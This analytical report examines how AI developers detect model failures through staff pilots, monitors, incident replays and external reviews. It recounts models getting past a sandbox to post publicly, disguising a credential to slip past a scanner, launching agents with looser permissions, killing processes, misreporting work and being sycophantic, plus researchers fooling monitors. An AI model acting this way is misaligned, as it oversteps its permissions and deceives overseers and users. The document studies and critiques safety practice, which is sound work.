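One failure happened in the internal evaluation that used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public training benchmark. The model developed PowerCool, an effective new schedule for reducing the learning rate (how far training adjusts a model's weights at each step). OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions, which ask participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and submitted the result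 to the public repository. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that came with the benchmark. It is hard to see this as an honest mistake, because the sandbox restriction was consistent with OpenAI's instruction and the model spent an hour getting past it.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions cite it, each with fewer training steps than the one before. OpenAI notes that a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote one of them. The company Prime Intellect was evaluating Opus on the benchmark, and Opus found the pull request, used its ideas and credited it. The leak did little obvious damage, and the other participants benefited. But OpenAI could not undo it, which would have mattered more if OpenAI's model had published customer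 data or a security flaw.

In the other detailed example, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to recover their private submissions from the evaluation's servers. An automated scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. It told the user what it was doing and why.

This example shows why OpenAI moved to trajectory-level monitoring. Checking each action separately may reveal no problem with any step, even though no one would have approved the result. OpenAI wanted a monitor that also assesses where the whole sequence of actions is leading. The model's output had disclosed the workaround, but this helped little because a disclosure in the middle of a long session is useful only if someone reads it in time.

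The private submissions and the GitHub post both involved an evaluation, so neither is clear evidence about ordinary staff work. OpenAI does not give similar detail about any failure during a task that an employee needed done.

OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these. It used the failures to write adversarial evaluations meant to match the length and variety of real sessions more closely. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. OpenAI says that training the model to retain them kept its behavior within bounds for longer. This could plausibly help a model that drifts from an early instruction, but it would not obviously have prevented the GitHub post, since OpenAI does not say that the model had forgotten about Slack.

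The new monitor reads the session as it develops and can pause it. It then alerts the user to look more closely, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Employees also got better tools for inspecting what a long-running model had done. Unlike Anthropic's offline monitoring, the new monitor can stop a problem in progress, but the person who decides whether to resume is also the one waiting for the result. If false alarms are frequent, users may start letting the model continue without much thought, as Anthropic suspected its own employees did when approving routine commands.

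### The replay

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of reconstructed internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity.

The post does not give the number of environments, the number of misaligned actions or the share of those actions that the safeguards caught before or after the changes, so "considerably more" could mean an improvement from 20 to 50 percent or from 60 to 95 percent. Tarre's news report, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026), repeats the company's account of the replay and adds no independent check.

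OpenAI also notes in a footnote that the model would not necessarily repeat its original misbehavior in the replay, because its behavior varies between runs and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. Counting what the safeguards caught is therefore reasonable, since a run without misbehavior can't show whether the monitor catches misbehavior. But OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same incidents, so good results on them are a minimum requirement. A harder test would use failures that the designers had not seen.

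OpenAI describes three of the missed actions. In one, the model started a second coding agent with looser permissions than the task needed. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to other live machines belonging to the same employee. It also tried to connect to colleagues' machines, without success or a good reason. In the third, the model was on a computer full of stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end, but the command timed out.

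It's debatable whether all three were low-severity. The last two did little harm partly because the attempts failed. If the command had not timed out, the outcome might have resembled the incident in which Opus 4.6 shut down all of a user's processes. A rating based on what happened suits an incident log, but what the action would have done is more relevant to judging a safeguard, because the next attempt may succeed.

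OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, though the number of users and sessions is unknown, and the first version of the system was deliberately conservative. OpenAI has since been adjusting the system to interrupt less often. It says the changes do not weaken the safeguards, but the replay took place before them.

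### Tests made from real sessions

Anthropic has also turned incidents from internal use into an evaluation of destructive actions in Claude Code. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 continued employees' sessions from just before the damage occurred, and a judge model labeled each new action as clearly destructive, borderline or neither.

This method makes comparison easy because both models are tested in the same situation. But when a model continues a session that another model began, it starts from decisions it might never have made and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic therefore used sessions from both models. Examining a single action also can't reveal the problem that concerned OpenAI, in which a sequence of actions looks unacceptable even though each step looks acceptable.

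| Test | Material from real use | What it tests | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, review before internal use | A week of prompts to coding agents | Early Mythos Preview | No separate figure |
| Anthropic, destructive actions | Sessions cut off before the damage | A model's next action | Mythos Preview less destructive than Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI, adversarial evaluations | Failures from internal use | The model, during improvement | Better results, then safer use; no figures |
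| OpenAI, replay | Environments of earlier failures | The new safeguards | More actions caught; no rate |

Both companies chose cases because something had gone wrong in them, which makes any later improvement look larger than it is. If a model does something destructive in one attempt out of five, a session selected for that action will usually go better when repeated, even if nothing has changed. Anthropic's comparison partly avoids this problem by running two models from the same starting points. OpenAI could have addressed it by also repeating the old cases with the old safeguards, but it does not say whether it did.

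Tests built from incidents also become less informative once developers train a model to do well on them, because a good score may then mean only that the model has learned those situations. OpenAI says that better results on its incident-based evaluations led to safer behavior in production, which is the right thing to check, but it publishes no numbers. Anthropic says that, apart from the review of training itself, its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview did not reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training.

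### Whether the harm has to come first

OpenAI concludes that its experience supports iterative deployment, its practice of starting with limited, monitored use. No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, but a laboratory that is ready to pause can use early failures to improve its tests and safeguards before giving more people access to the model.

The Mythos Preview review supports the first part of this argument. Anthropic tried to find the dangerous behavior in advance with a dozen assessments and real prompts, but it saw the worst of it only after weeks of varied use by employees. Its reasons for missing the behavior would apply to most short reviews. A longer review would find more, but limiting access would still conflict with testing a wide range of work.

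However, in each case the developer added the safeguard only after the harm had occurred. Anthropic added its filters against data transfers after Mythos Preview had exposed confidential information, and OpenAI built its monitor after the model had published a result that it could not take back. Starting with a small group of users limits how many people can trigger an incident, but a single session with the wrong credentials can still do serious damage.

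OpenAI's examples also weaken its case that internal use was necessary. The GitHub post happened in an evaluation, and the problem appeared because the task was long and realistic and gave the model a reason to reach the outside world. A laboratory could set up such tasks before giving employees the model, using dummy accounts and a copy of the public repository. Developers can also measure forgotten instructions in long simulated sessions, without involving staff. OpenAI may have learned from experience which tests to write, but it can now run them before the next pilot.

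How much early harm is acceptable depends mainly on whether the first serious incident is likely to be visible and reversible. Most of the incidents reported so far were noticeable, and the damage was limited to lost work, leaked material and some embarrassment. Iterative deployment is a sensible way to handle such failures. It protects much less against a model whose first serious failure is well hidden or can't be repaired, and both become more likely as models become more capable.

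Fixing a failure in one model also doesn't guarantee that it stays fixed in later ones. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview sometimes started helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. In September, it found cases of Mythos 5.1 launching helper agents with permission checks disabled and trying to work around safety classifiers. Anthropic put these at fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, the same upper limit as before. Because both figures are upper limits, we can't tell from them whether the months of new training and controls made the behavior less common.

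The approach also relies on good records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, discusses a permission bypass that had no monitoring record, so the company could not confirm part of its account. Controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass came later. Without a record, a laboratory may still learn that something went wrong and pause the model, but it can't turn the session into a test or replay it against a new safeguard.

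## What staff use misses

A laboratory can replay a failure only if somebody saw it happen. Employees may use a model for weeks without encountering a particular fault, because it is very rare or because only a different kind of user would provoke it. They may also mistake a fault for good work, or report it and see the company release the model anyway.

### Rare behavior

If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that n independent sessions all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

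An internal pilot may have little chance of revealing a rare failure. In an invented example, a model deletes the wrong files in 1 session out of 100,000, and employees run 50,000 sessions before release. The chance of at least one such deletion during the pilot is 39 percent. If employees don't notice these deletions, the laboratory depends on its monitor. A monitor that reads 10 percent of sessions and recognizes 80 percent of the cases it reads has about a 4 percent chance of catching one during the pilot. After release, customers who run ten million sessions a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

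The formula also gives the value of a clean record. If n sessions all went well, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, because at that rate a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. For the invented pilot, the results look like this:

| What the laboratory relies on (invented figures) | Effective number of sessions | Chance of catching a case | Highest rate a clean record leaves plausible | Daily cases among customers at that rate |
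|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions read, all cases recognized | 50,000 | 39% | 6 in 100,000 | 600 |
| 10% of sessions read, 80% of cases recognized | 4,000 | 4% | 75 in 100,000 | 7,500 |

A monitor that found nothing would therefore not rule out a fault 75 times as common as the real one. The 10 percent is close to the share Anthropic has reported for Claude Code, but Anthropic samples individual actions rather than whole sessions, so a fault that takes several steps has several chances of being sampled.

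Staff sessions are not independent and do not resemble what customers will do, although all of the above assumes both. The same engineers return to the same code with the same tools, so fifty of their sessions may test the model little more than one would. Suppose the 50,000 hypothetical sessions cover 1,000 kinds of work, with 50 sessions of each, and the fault always appears in 1 kind of work out of 100,000 and never in the others. The average rate is the same as before, but the chance of seeing the fault at least once drops from 39 percent to about 1 percent.

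Staff can miss faults that appear only on a narrow range of prompts. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes treated details from a fictional story about a misaligned AI as true, including a chicken company that was supposedly involved in its training. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts from one of its own experiments that had ended up in the training data without the instructions that explained the fiction. The model mostly did this when a prompt used the experiment's unusual formatting or asked about animal welfare. An engineer who used that version only to fix bugs could have worked with it for months without seeing the fault.

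In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) let the risk vary from request to request. If request i has probability p_i of producing the behavior, the chance of at least one case in n requests is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Much of the total risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

A request that nearly always gets a harmless answer may still have a small, measurable chance of getting a harmful one, so testers can look for a fault before it happens. Jones and colleagues measured this chance, p, for each request in a small set and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to forecast the highest chance of a harmful answer in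 a much larger set. Using 900 requests, they predicted the highest chance among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 percent of their misuse forecasts.

Another AI model wrote the requests, so these results come from an automated test. The method also depends on the large set resembling the small one. A laboratory could apply the method to its engineers' requests, but it would learn only what to expect from requests by many more engineers.

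OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write its own. The requests are real but nobody receives the answers, so the evidence falls between real use and simulation. Even with samples far larger than a staff pilot's, OpenAI does not expect to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

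### Users unlike the staff

Staff use can't reveal faults that appear only with kinds of users the laboratory doesn't employ, no matter how many sessions staff run. Anthropic drew "weak assurance" from staff testing of Claude Opus 4, but that assurance covered only ordinary use in AI research and development, which leaves out most of what customers do.

Staff use also misses what Anthropic called the most concerning problem in its testing of Opus 4, the model's compliance with plainly harmful system prompts. In simulated tests, early candidates told to act as shopping assistants for illegal markets ordered drugs and stolen identity information, and one searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Other candidates gave advice on attacking infrastructure. In a more targeted test, the system prompt described an application meant to deceive its own users, such as a medical advice service selling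 sham products, and the early snapshots almost always complied.

Anthropic had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, but it did not think the omission was the sole cause. By release, Opus 4 very rarely behaved this way. Getting it to do so generally required a person to supply a harmful system prompt and also write part of the model's answers, often with expert knowledge that typical users lack.

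Anthropic credits the discovery to its alignment testing and does not say whether any employee met the problem during ordinary work. None would have, because engineers fixing bugs don't tell the model to run a criminal business, and without such an instruction these snapshots had a strong aversion to harmful requests. The company-wide testing exercise was also a weak check because it probably came after most of the repairs.

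Hostile users also spend time and use tools in ways that employees rarely do. One kind of attack on Opus 4 works only for developers who connect their own software to the model, not in the ordinary chat app. Another uses very long prompts. In one of Anthropic's tests of that technique, Opus 4 acted on requests for harmful advice about 25 percent of the time, almost the same rate as earlier models. Employees would not have discovered this through ordinary coding work, even over thousands of sessions.

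Laboratories rely mostly on simulations to learn how their models treat vulnerable users. In the audits of Opus 4, the auditor model sometimes played a person who seemed manic or delusional, and Anthropic saw very little of concern. In a separate set of conversations, simulated users claimed supernatural powers or promoted conspiracy theories. Opus 4 disagreed in the vast majority of cases but sometimes gave in when the user insisted. Employees who acted out such conversations would also be testing the model deliberately, and they would know that the claims were false.

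A laboratory's staff and its customers also differ in language. Outside customers who tried Claude Opus 4.6 before release reported that it occasionally switched languages unexpectedly, but Anthropic does not list this problem among the incidents from staff use. The Opus 4.6 card also has a case study on whether the model defers to governments when a user writes in the local language. Anthropic's earlier audits of Opus 4 included languages and settings outside the English-speaking West and found largely consistent behavior. That is reassuring, but those audits used simulated users too.

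Customers also build products on the model, with system prompts and tools that the laboratory has never seen. Anthropic says it cannot directly observe some situations "in training or in small pilot deployments", and gives this as a reason for its automated audits. But these audits can only test situations that the auditor model generates or a researcher suggests.

An unrepresentative sample can make forecasts of a model's behavior less accurate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when they started from recent ChatGPT conversations, and by a factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Employees' coding sessions would probably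 be a worse guide to ChatGPT than WildChat, which at least contains chats by members of the public. Williams and colleagues did not test this, and they left employee traffic out of their ChatGPT sample.

### External pilot use of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap for Opus 4.6. The small pilot with outside customers dealt mostly with capabilities and usability, so the company added a larger analysis of conversations from the Claude website and app. Users had rated these conversations, or automated classifiers had flagged them as potentially harmful. Claude Opus 4.5 judged how well Claude had followed its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Anthropic then clustered the problems and identified seven types.

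Some of the failures would be familiar to an employee, such as invented facts, false statements about what Claude can do, and claims to have finished work it had only partly done. Others have more to do with conversation. Claude overpraised the user's work, reversed its opinion as soon as the user disagreed, or was hostile without provocation.

The seventh type, "ethical boundary erosion", is the least likely to come up at work. It occurs when a user persuades Claude, over a long conversation, to do something it would correctly have refused at the start. Anthropic found this far more often than it found unacceptable material in the first few turns. A test that sends a single harmful request would miss it, and so would an employee who has no reason to keep trying to persuade Claude.

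Anthropic built two evaluations from these categories. The first estimated how common each problem was in rated or flagged conversations from a week in late January 2026 when Anthropic was comparing Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The second used conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 had already shown a problem. Both Opus models answered five times each at the same point in the conversation, and Anthropic counted how often the problem returned.

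The two evaluations gave different results on some of the most important problems. In the January conversations, users talked Opus 4.6 out of its ethical boundaries less often than they did Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 more often misrepresented how much work it had completed. In the repeated conversations, Opus 4.6 was no better at keeping to its boundaries, but it misrepresented its work and invented facts less often.

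The January result on completed work deserves more weight because those conversations involved the two models being compared, while the others had already gone wrong with a different model. Anthropic had to discard some repeated answers, because a model that stops to ask a question or use a tool may never reach the point where the original went wrong. If one Opus model stops this way more often than the other, the comparison is biased. Anthropic also had not fully validated the automated judgments for some categories.

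Neither evaluation measures the rate across all conversations, since both started with ones that somebody had rated or a classifier had flagged. They may miss many cases of misrepresented work in particular, because a user who believes the work is complete has no reason to complain, and a classifier that looks for harmful content won't flag a false progress report.

Still, the analysis found boundary erosion and a possible increase in misrepresented work, neither of which is among the incidents listed from staff use of Opus 4.6. It used conversations from Anthropic's own website and app, so it did not cover customers who build the model into their own software.

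### A warning that did not stop a release

In the cases so far, employees had little chance of seeing the problem. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers did sense that something was wrong with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI recognized that this could be a safety problem for people who rely on the model emotionally or have poor mental health.

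Before each launch, experienced model behavior designers at OpenAI spend significant time talking to the new version. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". They are deliberate tests, so they don't show what employees would have noticed during ordinary work. Some testers said the update felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

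Some experts had a vague feeling that something was wrong with the update, but OpenAI's prepared evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

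The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that training on these ratings weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A model that had learned to seek approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial.

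The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, a problem that a few experts could only partly describe became clear to OpenAI by Sunday, through early usage and feedback. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

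Some harm may take longer to appear than complaints do. One flattering answer is a minor annoyance to a tester, but repeated flattery may do real damage to someone who asks the same model for advice every evening and keeps being told they are right. Short staff tests and brief trials don't last long enough to follow such a person. OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

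A gradual shift can also be invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic analyzed pre-release use of an intermediate snapshot of Opus 4 and found that the model was somewhat more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to enthusiastically reinforce the user's values. Anthropic noted that this might include sycophancy as well as harmless behavior. It found the difference by comparing many conversations, and an individual user probably wouldn't have reported it.

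OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, unease alone is a poor reason to hold one back, even though the testers were right this time. It is better to find out quickly what is bothering them and test for it. Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.6 when it turned early anecdotes about overeager actions into new evaluations. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the figures are good, and in some cases to offer an early version to users who volunteer to give feedback.

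### Changes between snapshots

The GPT-4o update also combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

A staff pilot has the same weakness because employees use a series of snapshots. In the invented example, suppose the 50,000 sessions are spread equally over five snapshots and the file-deleting fault first appears in the last one. Only 10,000 sessions could then reveal the fault, and the chance that at least one does falls from 39 percent to about 10 percent. Customers get the last snapshot, which may also be the one employees have used for the shortest time.

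Because models change during development, early reports can also overstate the released model's problems. Anthropic found that the earliest snapshots of Opus 4 were frequently incoherent, behaved very differently from one session to the next, and took on characters with undesirable goals. The final model took on such characters only when a prompt invited it to fairly directly, so combining all the early reports would have made it seem much more erratic than it was.

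One remedy is to run the new model on sessions recorded with an older one. OpenAI took about 120,000 coding sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 continue them from the same point. Williams and colleagues could not let the unreleased model act on live systems, so they had another AI model simulate the results of its commands. They gave this simulator a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to some services.

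To check realism, the researchers asked a third model to tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. When the simulation had this help, the third model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the help, it did so only 11.6 percent of the time. In this simulation, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, which OpenAI learned before employees had to find out for themselves. A laboratory could run the same simulation on each new snapshot, but it would only cover the kinds of work its staff had already done.

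Behavior also changes after release. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this. Even if a pilot measured the rate perfectly one month, the rate could be different the next.

### Plausible work and late discovery

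Some faults are common enough for employees to encounter but go unreported because the work looks right. The special cases that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to pass tests were one example. Another is invented information. Anthropic used classifiers to search Opus 4's written reasoning during training for signs that the model was giving information it knew or suspected was invented. The classifiers found such signs in 0.13 percent of outputs, down from 0.31 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the lower rate held in staff use, 50,000 outputs would include about 65 cases, and users who saw only the final answers would not see the model's doubt.

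Anthropic reports that an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts from Opus 4.6 found more examples, including invented stock prices, claims of success when only some tests had passed, and confident answers after reasoning that had noted uncertainty. The model also sometimes claimed to have used a tool that had failed or that it had never called. The transcripts come from snapshots of a model still in training, so they don't show how often the released model does the same. To catch such errors, a user would have to check the model's claims, for example by looking up the stock price they had asked it for.

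OpenAI found a similar problem in customer use. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had done a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as a form of reward hacking. To the user it looks like an ordinary researched answer, and the sum may be correct. Williams and colleagues found after GPT-5.1 came out that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed the behavior before release.

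Williams and colleagues then underestimated the same behavior in GPT-5.4. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They fixed their predictions before looking at the results, but they had changed the method after GPT-5.4's release, so OpenAI would not have had quite this forecast when it decided to release the model.

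At the observed rate, 50,000 turns would contain about 18 cases of calculator hacking. That is common enough to occur in a staff pilot, if employees used the model in the same way as customers. But it would have appeared in user reports only if somebody had opened the record of what the browser had done.

Some of the serious incidents of 2026 were discovered later than others, partly because of where they arose. Those involving early versions of Claude Mythos Preview happened during staff use. Anthropic discovered them after its 24-hour review but before the release to customers.

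OpenAI's long-running model made its GitHub post during an internal evaluation, and the post was found fairly early. But when a model can act in public, even quick detection may come too late to undo what it did.

Claude Mythos 5.1's habit of guessing credentials arose in training. Employees could have seen the habit while using the model for their own work, but finding its cause required examining the training tasks.

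## What reaches the published card and who can check it

Employee complaints and monitor flags start as internal records. The laboratory then decides which cases to describe in the system card, how serious to call them, and whether to say how much use produced them. Even when these decisions are reasonable, they can leave readers unable to check the published account.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described several cases in a standalone report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which sorts them into four categories. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the organizations and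 gave less detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Those are good reasons, but readers then have to accept Anthropic's judgment of how severe the cases were. The company says they had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. An agency that received a form from Claude might judge the severity differently.

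Severity labels raise the same problem. While testing Claude Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model use a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated this low severity and said it was reporting the incident for transparency. OpenAI also described the actions its new safeguards missed in the July replay as "low-severity", without defining the term.

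### What "rare" tells a reader

In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic said that the model "very rarely" took security-sensitive actions in Claude Code. Anthropic gave neither the number of cases nor the number of actions it checked, so the rate could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called some workarounds "rare" and the use of helper agents without permission checks "very rare", and put both at fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Including the figure is much better than using the labels alone, since it rules out a rate of one in a thousand. But the same limit covers both labels, so the reader can't tell how far apart "rare" and "very rare" are.

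Anthropic's summary also leaves out the number of completions it monitored. The limit would allow almost 1,000 cases in 10 million completions, but fewer than 10 in 100,000. Readers also can't tell from the limit how many tasks went wrong. If each task took 500 completions and each case occurred in a different task, nearly 5 percent of tasks could have been affected. These completion counts are invented, but Anthropic could publish the real ones without revealing anything about the incidents.

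| What the laboratory publishes | Example | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| A rate | Mythos 5.1: under 0.01% of monitored completions | An upper limit per completion, but not the number of cases or affected tasks |
| A word such as "rare" | Sonnet 4.5: "very rarely" | It happened, and the laboratory considered it uncommon |
| A statement that monitoring found nothing | Mythos 5.1: no overtly malicious actions | The monitors did not find it in what they covered |
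| Nothing | A behavior the card does not mention | Neither that it happened nor that it didn't |

Publishing a figure also lets outsiders dispute the laboratory's conclusion. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that double the pace of its AI research, and the company did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 met it. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed, citing an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The interval includes 2, so it doesn't rule out a doubling. He also cited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, though for a different internal model.

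According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold. It did so in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, and based the decision on what it expected from future models. If Anthropic had published only a word such as "moderate", Mowshowitz would have had much less information to examine.

### Comparing the laboratories

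Anthropic repeats its headings for pilot use across system cards, as in those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which makes it easier for readers to notice when a later card omits a subject. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months and says it wants to release standalone reports more often. These reports can cover incidents discovered between model releases.

OpenAI's July post describes how individual incidents unfolded in more detail than most of Anthropic's pilot-use passages do, but it doesn't give the number of users, sessions or incidents. OpenAI can evidently count staff sessions, since it used about 120,000 of them to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. It may not have had a usable count of incidents for the long-running model, but it could probably have reported how many sessions it monitored.

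Google and Meta also hold information about staff use. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. So if a model card from Google or Meta omitted staff use, that would not show that the company had nothing to report. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did not take part, but its absence is not evidence of what its employees have or have not seen.

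METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. This conclusion is about what was possible and does not mean that anyone had found such a deployment.

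METR saw nonpublic information from all four companies, but it deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It also let companies redact or anonymize their information, and it noted this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers can't use the report to decide which company has the safest internal use, and a company that appears less often in the examples may have approved fewer of them.

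### What METR saw and disputed in 2025

METR had more detailed access to a single company, Anthropic, in 2025, when it reviewed the company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to commit serious sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. It described the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not negligible.

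Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes challenging the company's safety arguments, also reviewed the case. Like METR, the team could read the passages Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked both to comment on the redactions. Its members probably understand the company's systems better than outsiders, but they work for the company whose argument they were judging.

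METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR: the full report, a draft of the internal team's review, sample data from the alignment tests of Opus 4, and internal evidence about how well the model could work on its own. Anthropic employees also answered questions in writing and on calls.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. For example, it asked whether any snapshot had deliberately done badly on tests, and whether training had directly rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look acceptable. METR could not publish the answers, but it disclosed that one had changed. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised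 parts of its report.

That correction is the clearest benefit of the review. Monitors rely partly on what a model writes while it works. If training discourages a model from writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out without giving them up. The internal reviewers had access to the same report, but METR's question prompted Anthropic to check.

METR had less success verifying Anthropic's other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, so it could compare their accounts. By the time it published, it had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

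METR agreed that the risk was very low but had three significant disagreements with the argument. It thought Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without reasoning about them in writing. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its alignment tests. Finally, it said Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models, which might be fairly easy if the company took few precautions. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues, and Anthropic dealt with many of METR's points before publication.

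In a recommendation directly relevant to pilot use, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, so that claims of "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing. Without such records, a reviewer can judge whether an argument is logical but can't tell whether the company left out unfavorable incidents.

The review was also narrow, because Anthropic (2025) excluded sycophancy and writing code to pass tests from its definition of sabotage. METR's agreement about catastrophic risk is therefore not evidence that Anthropic fully reported these everyday faults.

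### Later access to internal systems

METR continued its reviews in 2026. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It reviewed versions dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to resemble the later one. It expected a similar update after reviewing a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR was therefore assessing arguments that the public could not yet read. In both cases, it included an appendix on how its two reviews differed.

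METR also tested Anthropic's monitors, on which every rate in a system card depends. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside the company, playing a misbehaving AI. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find doing the same very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

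OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

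| Review | What the evaluators could examine | Who controlled what they published |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Full report, sample test data, one employee interview | Anthropic reviewed the text first and changed nothing |
| METR, four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and information about their use | Companies could redact their information or quietly withdraw, but could not veto the final report |
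| METR and Redwood, OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | OpenAI received 61 pages and could redact the public summary |
| METR, Anthropic, from October 2026 | Systems and tools at roughly employee level | METR publishes; Anthropic can have certain kinds of information removed |

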